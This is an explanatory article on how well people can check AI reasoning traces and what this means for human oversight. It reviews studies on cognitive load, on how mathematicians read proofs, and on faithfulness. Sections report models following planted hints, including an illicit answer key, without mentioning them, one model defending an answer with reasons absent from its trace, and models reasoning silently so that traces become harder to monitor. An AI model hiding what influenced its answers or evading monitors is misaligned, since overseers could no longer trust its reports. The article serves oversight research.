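# How well people understand and check step-by-step explanations written by AI, and what this means for human oversight

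## What a person reading AI reasoning is asked to do

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning, before they give an answer. Researchers adopted this method because models do better at arithmetic and logic when they work through a problem in steps than when they answer at once. Since the steps are mostly in ordinary language, people have also begun to read them to judge whether to accept the answer. Human oversight of AI, in which people watch a system's work and can reject, correct or stop it, often relies on this kind of reading.

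Text that looks like a model's reasoning can come from several sources, and checking it involves several tasks. A person may do some of these tasks well and others badly.

### What the reader has on the screen

A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer, and it may include false starts. A *trace summary* is a short version of the trace for the user to read. An *after-the-fact explanation* is text a model writes to explain an answer that is already fixed, for instance when a user asks a chatbot to justify its answer. A *formal proof* is an argument written in a strict logical language, such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The reader of a formal proof can leave the steps to the program but still has to make sure that the proven statement is the one that matters.

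Users of the leading commercial products mostly see summaries and after-the-fact explanations. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Developers can get only a summary, which a different model writes. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it, and users who try to get the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused. OpenAI says its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also reason internally before they respond. According to developers in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's hosted models offer a summary instead of the raw text, while gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, shows its reasoning in full. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) argues that general users have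 no established routine for inspecting intermediate steps because mainstream products often hide them.

A sample on Anthropic's page shows two of these texts together, a summary and an answer, for a question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary includes the name of a method, three divisions and the result, 21. The answer has a heading and its own explanation of the method. A reader who finds a gap in such a summary cannot tell whether the original reasoning had the gap or the summarising model left something out. A full trace would settle that, but it might still not match the process that produced the answer (researchers call this match *faithfulness*).

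### Four tasks and one bathroom

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, includes one about a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The problem asks for the area in square feet. Ten half-foot tiles make 5 feet and twenty make 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a model gives this solution instead:

1. A tile is 6 inches long and a foot is 12 inches, so each tile measures 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 feet.
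2. The width is 10 × 0.5 = 5 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 0.5 = 12 feet.
4. The area equals the width times the length.
5. 5 × 12 = 60, so the area is 60 square feet.

*Comprehension* means knowing what each step says and how the steps support one another. Here the reader has to see that step 1 converts inches to feet, that steps 2 and 3 both use the result, and that step 5 combines the two lengths. A reader could explain all of this correctly and still not notice the mistake of taking half of 20 to be 12.

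*Verification* means judging whether the reasoning and its answer are correct. A reader can go through the steps or work out the answer independently. For example, if an AI says that a floor with 200 tiles, each covering a quarter of a square foot, has an area of 60 square feet, a reader can multiply to get 50 and know that the answer is wrong without reading the solution.

*Error localization* means identifying the step where the reasoning goes wrong. For example, a wrong answer may appear in step 5 even though the multiplication there is correct, because of an error in step 3. The reader has to distinguish the step that introduces an error from later steps that carry it forward.

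Finally, the reader decides whether to rely on the answer. This *decision to rely* depends on the reasoning, but also on how serious a mistake would be and whether another check is available. A cautious person may reject the 60 and measure the floor without having found any fault in the reasoning. Someone in a hurry may order the tiles because 60 sounds about right. Accepting a wrong answer is called *overreliance*.

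Experiments show that people can be better at judging whether a solution is correct than at finding its faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each, in one of four formats. Readers of plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly but identified the faulty step only 66.1% of the time, which suggests that some readers sensed a problem but could not locate it. The 73.5% figure is hard to interpret, however, because nine of the ten solutions were faulty. A participant who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

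False alarms, in which a reader marks correct reasoning as faulty, are worth counting separately. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) did so with 50 participants and six ways of laying out a solution. One layout, Least-to-Most, breaks a problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. Its readers found the planted error in 90.5% of faulty solutions, but they also reported errors in 20.8% of correct ones. They barely agreed on which step supplied an important supporting fact or check, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking is a single skill, although agreement is only a rough measure of comprehension, and the percentages rest on few judgments because each participant saw each layout just once in the error task.

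*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies to examine the decision to rely on a model. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and both tended to be lower among people who reported an error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the reasoning chains that contradicted themselves but in only 39.4% of those that left out a needed step. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the participant missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust.

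Those ratings are a proxy for reliance, since nobody in the study had to act on a verdict. Unlike the bathroom example, moral scenarios also have no single right answer, so readers cannot check the verdict another way. Still, people who missed an error rated the verdict almost as highly as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale).

Human oversight depends on all of these abilities because different powers of oversight require different ones. To reject a bad output, a person has to recognise that it is bad. To correct it, they usually have to find where it went wrong, and sometimes explain why, which *When the Chain Breaks* treats as a further task. To stop a system in time, someone has to withhold acceptance before the output takes effect. Programmers have compilers and other tools that catch some faults automatically, but Schröppel (2026) points out in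 *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that most other fields lack such tools and leave the checking to people. If those people cannot tell good reasoning from bad, their approval offers no protection, even if it satisfies a legal duty of oversight.

### How much a reader can hold in mind

All four tasks draw on *working memory*, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two well-known estimates of its size, about seven units from the psychologist George Miller and about four from Nelson Cowan. Its contents fade quickly unless the person rehearses them.

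These limits apply mainly to unfamiliar material. Once a person has organised knowledge in long-term memory, they recall it as a single unit, however much detail it contains. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the example of chess, where Adriaan de Groot traced players' skill to their memory of board positions and the best move for each.

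*Cognitive load theory*, which John Sweller and others began to develop in the 1980s to improve teaching, builds on these facts. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. It depends on *element interactivity*, the number of items a person must hold in mind together because none of them makes sense alone. Memorising the symbols of the chemical elements is tedious, but a student can learn sodium's without thinking about chlorine's, so the load at any moment is low. An equation has far fewer parts, but a student has to consider them together. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) counts 28 interacting elements for a beginner solving a/b = c for a, and perhaps one for an expert, who recalls the whole procedure at once.

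The theory divides load by its source. *Intrinsic load* comes from how difficult the material is for a particular reader, and it changes only if the material or the reader's knowledge changes. *Extraneous load* comes from how the material is presented. In a geometry example from Chen and colleagues, a student who has to match a written solution to a separate diagram deals with about eight elements, mostly from searching for the relevant angles. When the same geometry is presented with the steps written onto the diagram, the student deals with about two.

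Earlier accounts added a third kind, *germane load*, for the effort that goes into learning itself. In 1998 Sweller and his co-authors assumed that when teachers reduced extraneous load, germane load took its place. Total load should then have stayed constant, but many studies found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now treat germane load as the share of working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic difficulty, rather than as a separate load. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes Slava Kalyuga, who has argued that the concept in its traditional form may be redundant, and *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* reports that more recent studies support a model with two kinds. Intrinsic and extraneous load are enough for thinking about how people check an argument.

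The bathroom solution can be used to test the counting method. For beginners, Chen and colleagues count every symbol in the worked solution of 3x = 9 as an element, which gives 15. By the same rule, step 3 of the bathroom solution has five elements: 20, the multiplication sign, 0.5, the equals sign and 12. The calculations in steps 1, 2 and 5 and the rule in step 4 (area, equals, width, times, length) also have five each, for a total of 25.

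A beginner has to relate five items to check the arithmetic in step 3. Deciding whether step 5 introduced the error means relating 15, because the reader also has to bring in the two lines that produced the 5 and the 12. Understanding how the whole solution fits together means relating all 25, several times what working memory can hold. An adult who sees at a glance that twenty halves make 10 has only two items to compare in step 3, the 10 and the 12.

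The way a solution is written can raise these numbers even when the problem stays the same. Suppose the model first calculates in square inches, reaches 60 × 120 = 7,200, then abandons the attempt and starts again in feet. The reader now has to distinguish the 60 that is a width in inches from the 60 in the final answer. The abandoned attempt was sound (7,200 ÷ 144 = 50), but a reader who does not finish it only has more to keep track of.

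Such counts are estimates because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure exactly what a reader already knows. They trust the method only when counts differ widely. They also have fewer examples from prose than from mathematics. In one prose example, a single paragraph about a rare genetic syndrome, they find at least 16 interacting ideas for a newcomer. An AI's reasoning about a medical or legal question is probably closer to that paragraph than to the bathroom example.

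The theory is also mainly about learning, and its advice may not carry over neatly to checking. Schröppel used it to design solutions in self-contained steps, so that a reader could check each step without remembering the rest. In a test with 80 people, those who saw this format found it easier to use and more useful than ordinary step-by-step text. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, against 68% for readers of ordinary text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The self-contained solutions were about three times as long, and the extra reading may have cancelled out any effort the structure saved. Schröppel did not measure cognitive load directly, so the experiment cannot show whether this happened.

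## Deciding what the reading must establish

A person who accepts 50 square feet as the area of the bathroom floor may believe that the floor measures 50 square feet, that the written steps prove it, or that the model reached 50 by taking those steps. Each belief needs its own evidence, so anyone setting up a checking task has to decide which of them readers should establish.

A reader can check whether *the answer is right* by calculating or measuring independently and ignoring the steps. Checking whether *the argument is sound* means confirming that every statement is true and that each step follows from earlier ones, which requires only the question, the explanation and some knowledge of the subject. Finding out whether *the text shows how the model reached its answer* requires experiments on the model to learn what it would have done if, for instance, a step had been missing or a detail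 in the question had been different.

A faulty argument can still reach the right answer. Suppose the model takes half of 20 to be 12, then writes 5 × 12 = 50, so that the second error cancels the first. Correct steps guarantee a right answer only if the premises match the question, so the reader has to check those too. A model that misread 20 tiles as 24 could calculate correctly from there and answer 60 instead of 50.

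A correct answer and a sound argument don't reveal how the model reached its answer. A manager might ask a model to compare two job applicants and mention that she prefers the first. The model recommends the first, correctly citing longer experience and better references. The recommendation may be right and the argument sound even if the model was simply following her preference. She would find out only when she preferred the weaker applicant and the model still agreed with her. Knowing the model's process would help her predict its next recommendation, whereas the argument supports only this one. Someone ordering tiles for a single floor can do without that knowledge, but someone deciding whether to let a model screen a thousand applicants probably needs it.

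### Why a valid argument may not be a record

A model writes its trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is all that carries over from one token to the next. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private shorthand. They would not write down many of their calculations, and an onlooker could misread the ones they did.

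Their other example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from pairing the earlier ones, first with last, second with second-last and so on, then multiplying each pair and adding the results. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A reader can confirm every number this way and still not know whether a program used this rule, used another formula or looked the numbers up. A program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads one back. The page would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong even though the program works correctly.

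These analogies show only that the text can differ from the process behind it. *State over Tokens* also cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers. None of this shows how far people misjudge the process behind ordinary traces, but one experiment has tested that directly.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in a trace influenced a later one. To test whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they removed the earlier sentence and had the model write the target again from the question and the remaining earlier sentences. They counted the target as causally dependent on the removed sentence if the new version differed in meaning from the original.

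The researchers made the models always choose the most probable next token, so chance could not cause a change. A separate language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers used only the clear cases at the two ends of the scale, and they agreed with all 200 of the ratings they reviewed by hand. They never tested the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write it again.

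The material came from 30 traces in which the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved 15 problems from GSM8K, the collection that includes the bathroom problem. Eighty people with university degrees and English as their first language answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target began when the influential sentence was removed. The best scorers earned a bonus.

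Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific or technical background, frequent use of AI, and more time on a question made no detectable difference. With 80 people, an average of 29% is probably a little better than chance on these questions.

The average also hides a difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen3's, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The score on Qwen3's traces suggests that participants were following some rule of their own that led them to the wrong sentence.

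Pooling their judgments helped somewhat. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the introduction, results and discussion all give 40%, and 42% of 25 is not a whole number.

### Misreading the process or the argument?

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people construct from a trace differs fundamentally from the model's process. The sample question in their paper is a good reason not to infer from this that people fail to understand what they read.

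In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance he runs each week. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. One of the four options restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres. Another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The other two are an opening remark about James doing sprints and a remark about understanding the components.

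The correct choice is the sentence about breaking the problem down, although a reader who follows the argument has good reason to choose the one containing the 60 metres. When the researchers removed the correct sentence, the model began a sentence about what to find first. Removing the sentence with the 60 metres did not have this effect, presumably because the figure was still in the question. Which sentence influenced the model has no bearing on whether the answer, that James runs 540 metres, is right.

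In another problem, about buying 16 glasses, the model has worked out a total of $64, and the target sentence expresses doubt: "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose an earlier calculation of the discounted price as the influential sentence, but it was "Okay, let's see", at the start of the trace. The doubt does not follow from any premise, so understanding the argument could not have led participants to the right choice.

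Participants did well when the sentence that logically supported the target step was also the one that influenced it. In a problem about a dance class, the target step was to calculate 25% of 16, and most people picked the influential sentence, which showed that 16 students remained.

So the experiment is good evidence that readers cannot infer a model's process from its trace, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether they understand the argument. Asking the same people which earlier sentence *supports* the target would have tested that separately. Some of Lim and colleagues' readers found most of the planted errors, which would be hard to explain if people could not follow this kind of reasoning at all.

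Deletion is an imperfect test even of process. It can miss a sentence the model uses if the same information appears elsewhere, and it can flag a sentence that affects what the model writes next but not its method or answer. Levy and colleagues also note that they tested single sentences on easy arithmetic. A reader might do better at a coarser question, such as whether the model worked forwards from the facts or backwards from a guess.

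### Hints that models follow and do not mention

Another way to study faithfulness is to plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 freely downloadable models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong option. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the hinted option. Young then searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

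Both the trace and the answer contained such words in 32.4% of cases. In 55.4% only the trace did, in 0.5% only the answer did, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone reading only the answers could therefore have noticed the hint in about a third of cases, and someone reading the traces in nearly nine out of ten. This is a strong argument for access to traces, which users of the leading commercial products mostly lack. However, a program searched for these words, and a person could miss them in a typical trace of more than 4,000 tokens.

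Some omissions are worse than others. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash gave good reasons for option A in its trace, noted that the answer key had C, and went with C. Its visible answer was just the letter, which would hide its reasons from a user without misrepresenting them. DeepSeek-R1's omission on a question about diabetic patients and catheters was more troubling. It found support for one option in its trace, then defended another in its visible answer with a plausible account of diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. According to Young, bare answers account for most of the omissions in the models that omitted hints most often, so the 55.4% is not a rate of invented explanations.

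The rates also depend heavily on the model and the hint. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. By type of hint, it was 38.7% for a professor's opinion and 62.7% for illicit information. An organisation would have to measure this share for the model it uses, and Young tested no proprietary models.

Young notes that the study measures mentions of a hint, not faithfulness. The search can match words such as "source" and "pattern" that appear in a long trace by chance, and it would miss a paraphrase. A model that would have picked the same wrong option without any hint also counts as having followed it, so some of the 11.8% that didn't mention the hint may be ordinary mistakes. Young cites a companion study in which the choice of measuring method changed the measured rate of faithfulness by up to 30 percentage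 points.

The results suggest that a human reader who sees the model defer to a stolen answer key has good reason to reject the answer, whether or not the rest of the trace is faithful. If the trace doesn't mention a key, that is much weaker evidence that none played a part. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that searching traces for signs of intended misbehaviour is worth doing alongside other safety methods, but will miss some misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that longer traces generally made it easier for automated monitors to detect what a model was doing.

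### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A trace can only show reasoning that the model writes down, and models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One of its tests measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested before it had solved problems that would take about six minutes at most. These figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and they come from a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

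The test shows what a model can do without writing, which may differ from what it does when it is free to write. It still weakens one reason for trusting traces, which is that at least some of the work has to pass through the text when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing. The bathroom problem would take a competition student far less than 40 minutes, or even six. A model like Astra could write five correct steps for it without needing any of them, and a reader couldn't tell.

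The ability to reason without a written trace seems to grow out of ordinary progress. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. They call their measures imperfect, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AISI's tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), and say that some of the decline has been faster than they anticipated.

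AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published earlier in 2026. They disagreed about whether future models will do all their reasoning in an internal state, with no text for anyone to read.

Readers can check an argument whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that solves a problem silently can still write out a full solution afterwards, and a reader can check that solution like any other. But it would be unwise to set up an oversight arrangement whose safety depends on readers working out the model's real reasons.

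People who do need to know how the AI reached its answer can sometimes test this without reading a step-by-step explanation. The manager could submit the same two applications several times with her preference stated and several times without it. If the recommendation tends to follow her preference, she has found the influence, even if the explanations don't mention it. This method works only for influences that someone thinks to test.

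| What the check should establish | What a human reader can contribute | What a human reader cannot contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | A separate calculation, a measurement or a comparison with a known result | A reliable verdict based on how convincing the text sounds |
| The argument is sound | A check of the premises against the question, and of each step against earlier ones | A judgment on steps that a summary leaves out or that lie beyond the reader's knowledge |
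| The text shows how the model reached its answer | A report of any suspicious influence the text mentions, and ideas about which influences to test | Assurance that nothing else influenced the answer, or that the model needed the steps it wrote |

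## How people read a long argument

A long argument does not fit into working memory, so a reader has to take it in piece by piece. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1970s, mostly with stories and textbook passages. Walter Kintsch's 1988 *construction-integration model* is one of the most influential accounts. It describes how people understand a text they have no particular reason to doubt. People read differently when they are looking for mistakes, as research on mathematicians shows.

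### From sentences to a picture of the floor

In Kintsch's account, a reader first recognises the words and turns each sentence into small units of meaning called propositions. Step 1 of the bathroom solution contains several, including "a tile is 6 inches long" and "a tile is 0.5 feet long". The reader then links propositions that have something in common, such as "a tile is 0.5 feet long" and "the width is 10 × 0.5 feet". The linked propositions form a mental record of what the text states.

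Readers also use their own knowledge to build a *situation model*, a representation of what the text is about. In this example, it is a rectangular floor covered in tiles. A reader with only the record of the text could repeat step 2 accurately, but would need the situation model to notice that a bathroom 500 feet long is absurd.

The model's name refers to the two steps in this process. During construction, each sentence brings loosely related ideas to mind, relevant or not, so "foot" may evoke both a unit of length and a part of the body. During integration, ideas that support one another grow stronger and the others fade. If the text is about length, the body part fades before most readers are aware of it.

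Texts leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps. The bathroom solution never states that there is no grout between the tiles, but its calculation of the width depends on this. Supplying such links is a normal part of understanding, but a reader who is checking an argument can overlook a missing link by supplying it themselves. That may be one reason why participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed missing steps much less often than contradictions.

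Kintsch and Teun van Dijk proposed that people process a text in cycles of roughly a sentence, carrying only a few propositions from one cycle to the next. Readers tend to keep what is recent and what seems important. If a new sentence connects to nothing they have kept, they must search their memory, look back at the page or guess at the connection.

Remembering only the important parts of an argument is efficient, but it can mean forgetting the evidence of a mistake. After step 3 of the faulty bathroom solution, a reader will probably remember that the floor is 5 feet by 12 but forget the 20 × 0.5 that produced the 12, and nothing in "5 by 12" looks wrong. Contradictions pose a similar problem, because a reader has to remember both statements to notice the conflict. If a solution gives a tile's length as 6 inches in step 1 and 8 inches in step 60, each statement looks fine on its own.

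### Reading a proof to find the mistake

Mathematical proof is the best-studied case of people reading an argument to check it. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. Each person judged whether each of six short proofs was valid, with no time limit. The first four were all attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

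| Proof | What it does | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats a number one more than a multiple of 3 as divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Supposes that n is not a multiple of 3 and derives a contradiction in each of two cases | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Goes straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Starts by assuming that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
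| 5 | Derives the integral of 1/x by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Argues that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, using a false statement | 0 | 8 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes, and every mathematician rejected all three. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, about as often as they would have by guessing. The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so the students had not rushed.

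The groups did differ in where they looked. Students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, against 45% for mathematicians. Mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another 78.8 times per proof, compared with 53.3 for students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. An Oxford University Press post on this research (2016) contrasts this back-and-forth movement with ordinary reading, which is fairly linear.

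Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for *warrants*, the justifications that connect one line to the next. Authors often leave these out. The reader then has to recognise that a step needs a warrant, work out what it is, and judge whether it holds.

The logic of Proof 6 is fine except for one line, which states that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, which leaves remainder 1 but whose only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The line contains no calculation to redo, so a reader catches the mistake by asking why the statement should be true.

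To test their explanation, Inglis and Alcock counted how often people reading Proof 6 looked from a line to the previous one and back again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a warrant was needed than where it was not, and students 5.0 more times. But six pairs of neighbouring lines needed a warrant and only two did not, so if these counts are totals, people who looked back more often everywhere would produce the same pattern. Eye movements also don't show why people look where they do. The mathematicians knew far more mathematics, which a novice would not learn by copying their eye movements.

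Weber (2008) summarises earlier studies that found similar difficulties among students. In one, eight undergraduates judging proofs of the theorem about 3 performed at chance level at first but improved when an interviewer's questions made them reflect. In another, 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason, so counting correct verdicts would have overstated how well the group found the flaw.

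### Do experts skim first?

Several of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study described reading a proof through for its overall structure before going back for the details. In a later survey by Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. The eye movements in the 2012 experiment did not fit this description. Someone who skimmed first would reach the last line early, but mathematicians first looked at it after 50% of their reading time, on average, and students after 66%.

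Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected in 2013 that an average can hide different strategies. By their count, half of the mathematicians had read through Proof 5 within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock pointed out in their reply, *Skimming*, that this count relied on single glances at the last line. One mathematician glanced at that line 0.6% of the way through their time and not again until 51%. A blink or a head movement could easily account for the early glance. When Inglis and Alcock plotted every glance, the fastest anyone had read through the proof was in about 30% of their time.

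The proofs may still have been too short to be worth skimming. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock had ten mathematicians each read a research paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages and the sessions from 17 to 65 minutes. Nobody reached the last third of their paper in the first third of the session. However, participants could only move through the pages in order, which makes skimming less convenient, and they were reading to write a short review rather than to find errors. Inglis and Alcock also acknowledge that mathematicians may consider an hour with a paper a skim.

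The eye-movement evidence seems stronger so far, at least for short proofs. It also gives anyone setting up a checking process a reason to observe readers as well as interview them. One mathematician in the 2012 experiment said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it closely, but her recorded eye movements showed otherwise.

Telling people to check may not change how they read. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked people either to judge a proof or to understand it, and found negligible differences in their reading behaviour. An instruction to "read carefully for errors" at the top of a screen could therefore have very little effect.

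### When the experts disagree

The mathematicians unanimously rejected the three flawed proofs but split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the other three. Proof 2 is mathematically sound, but one of the five who rejected it complained that the steps were in the wrong order and poorly explained. Proof 5 drew more serious objections. One mathematician could not tell which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function it used, and another thought it probably valid but worried about its unstated assumptions.

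Twelve people are too few to show how common such disagreement is, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a single proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing a reason others had given for rejecting it. More of them would presumably have changed their minds if they had merely overlooked a problem, so the disagreement looks more like a difference in standards.

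Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians evaluate five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument based on a picture and another that relied on a computer, both of which they regarded as unusual.

Experts are likely to agree about plain errors and ordinary arguments, but to disagree about how much an argument may leave out. They will therefore disagree about AI reasoning that skips steps. The people who run the checking can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding beforehand what a reader may take for granted. A medical reviewer, for example, would need to know whether an unreferenced claim about a standard drug dose counts as a gap.

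*Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) describes mathematicians as reading proofs line by line and in larger blocks, and also as relying on other mathematicians who have already read them. People checking AI reasoning lack this last source of assurance, because a model writes a new trace for each question and they are usually the first to read it.

### Feeling that one understands

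Readers decide when to stop partly by whether they feel they have understood, and that feeling can be wrong. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

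Their experiments tested knowledge that people already had, or believed they had, rather than their understanding of a text in front of them. But a written solution probably makes the illusion easier to fall into. Each step is on the page when readers need it, so they don't discover what they could not have reconstructed alone.

People tend to think they have understood a text if it reads smoothly, which adds to the problem because language models write smoothly whether or not they are right. One proposed remedy was to make text physically harder to read, for example with an awkward typeface. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that this improved people's accuracy on reasoning problems. Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues had difficulty replicating the result in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*. Alter and colleagues replied that Thompson's group had misunderstood what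 accuracy meant on these tasks. Because the result is disputed, making text harder to read is not a sensible safeguard.

Research on AI explanations often measures only whether people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested diagrams of how an AI system reached its decisions, with and without accompanying text from a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the system. These ratings don't measure whether people could predict the system's next decision or spot a bad one.

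### More words, more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers. In the experiments on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia questions.

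Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones, and 9 for the bare statements. The researchers also varied how certain the model sounded. They rotated the versions among participants so that each question appeared about equally often in every version.

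Long explanations produced more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The researchers report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The factor was 25 for long against short explanations and more than 100 for short explanations against bare statements, both strong evidence. Bayes factors do not measure the size of an effect, so these values do not show how much confidence rose.

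Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the probability that people would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, meaning the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

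Most participants knew too little about the questions to judge the explanations on their merits. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who can check the steps themselves may respond to length differently.

Participants were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". In cases where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the model's default explanations.

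It is unclear how far this carries over to reasoning traces. The explanations were all written after the fact by models that are now old. The longest had a median of 115 words, whereas a raw trace can run to thousands, and people may find such a trace tiresome rather than convincing. The long explanations also contained more reasons than the short ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of reasons.

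No direct replication of the length comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but two related experiments found similar effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without an explanation. Explanations made people more confident, less likely to ask a follow-up question, and more reliant on the model whether it was right or wrong. When people saw an explanation but no sources, they answered correctly 78.2% of the time if the model was right and 17.2% if it was wrong. Without an explanation, they were correct less often when the model was right and more often when it was wrong.

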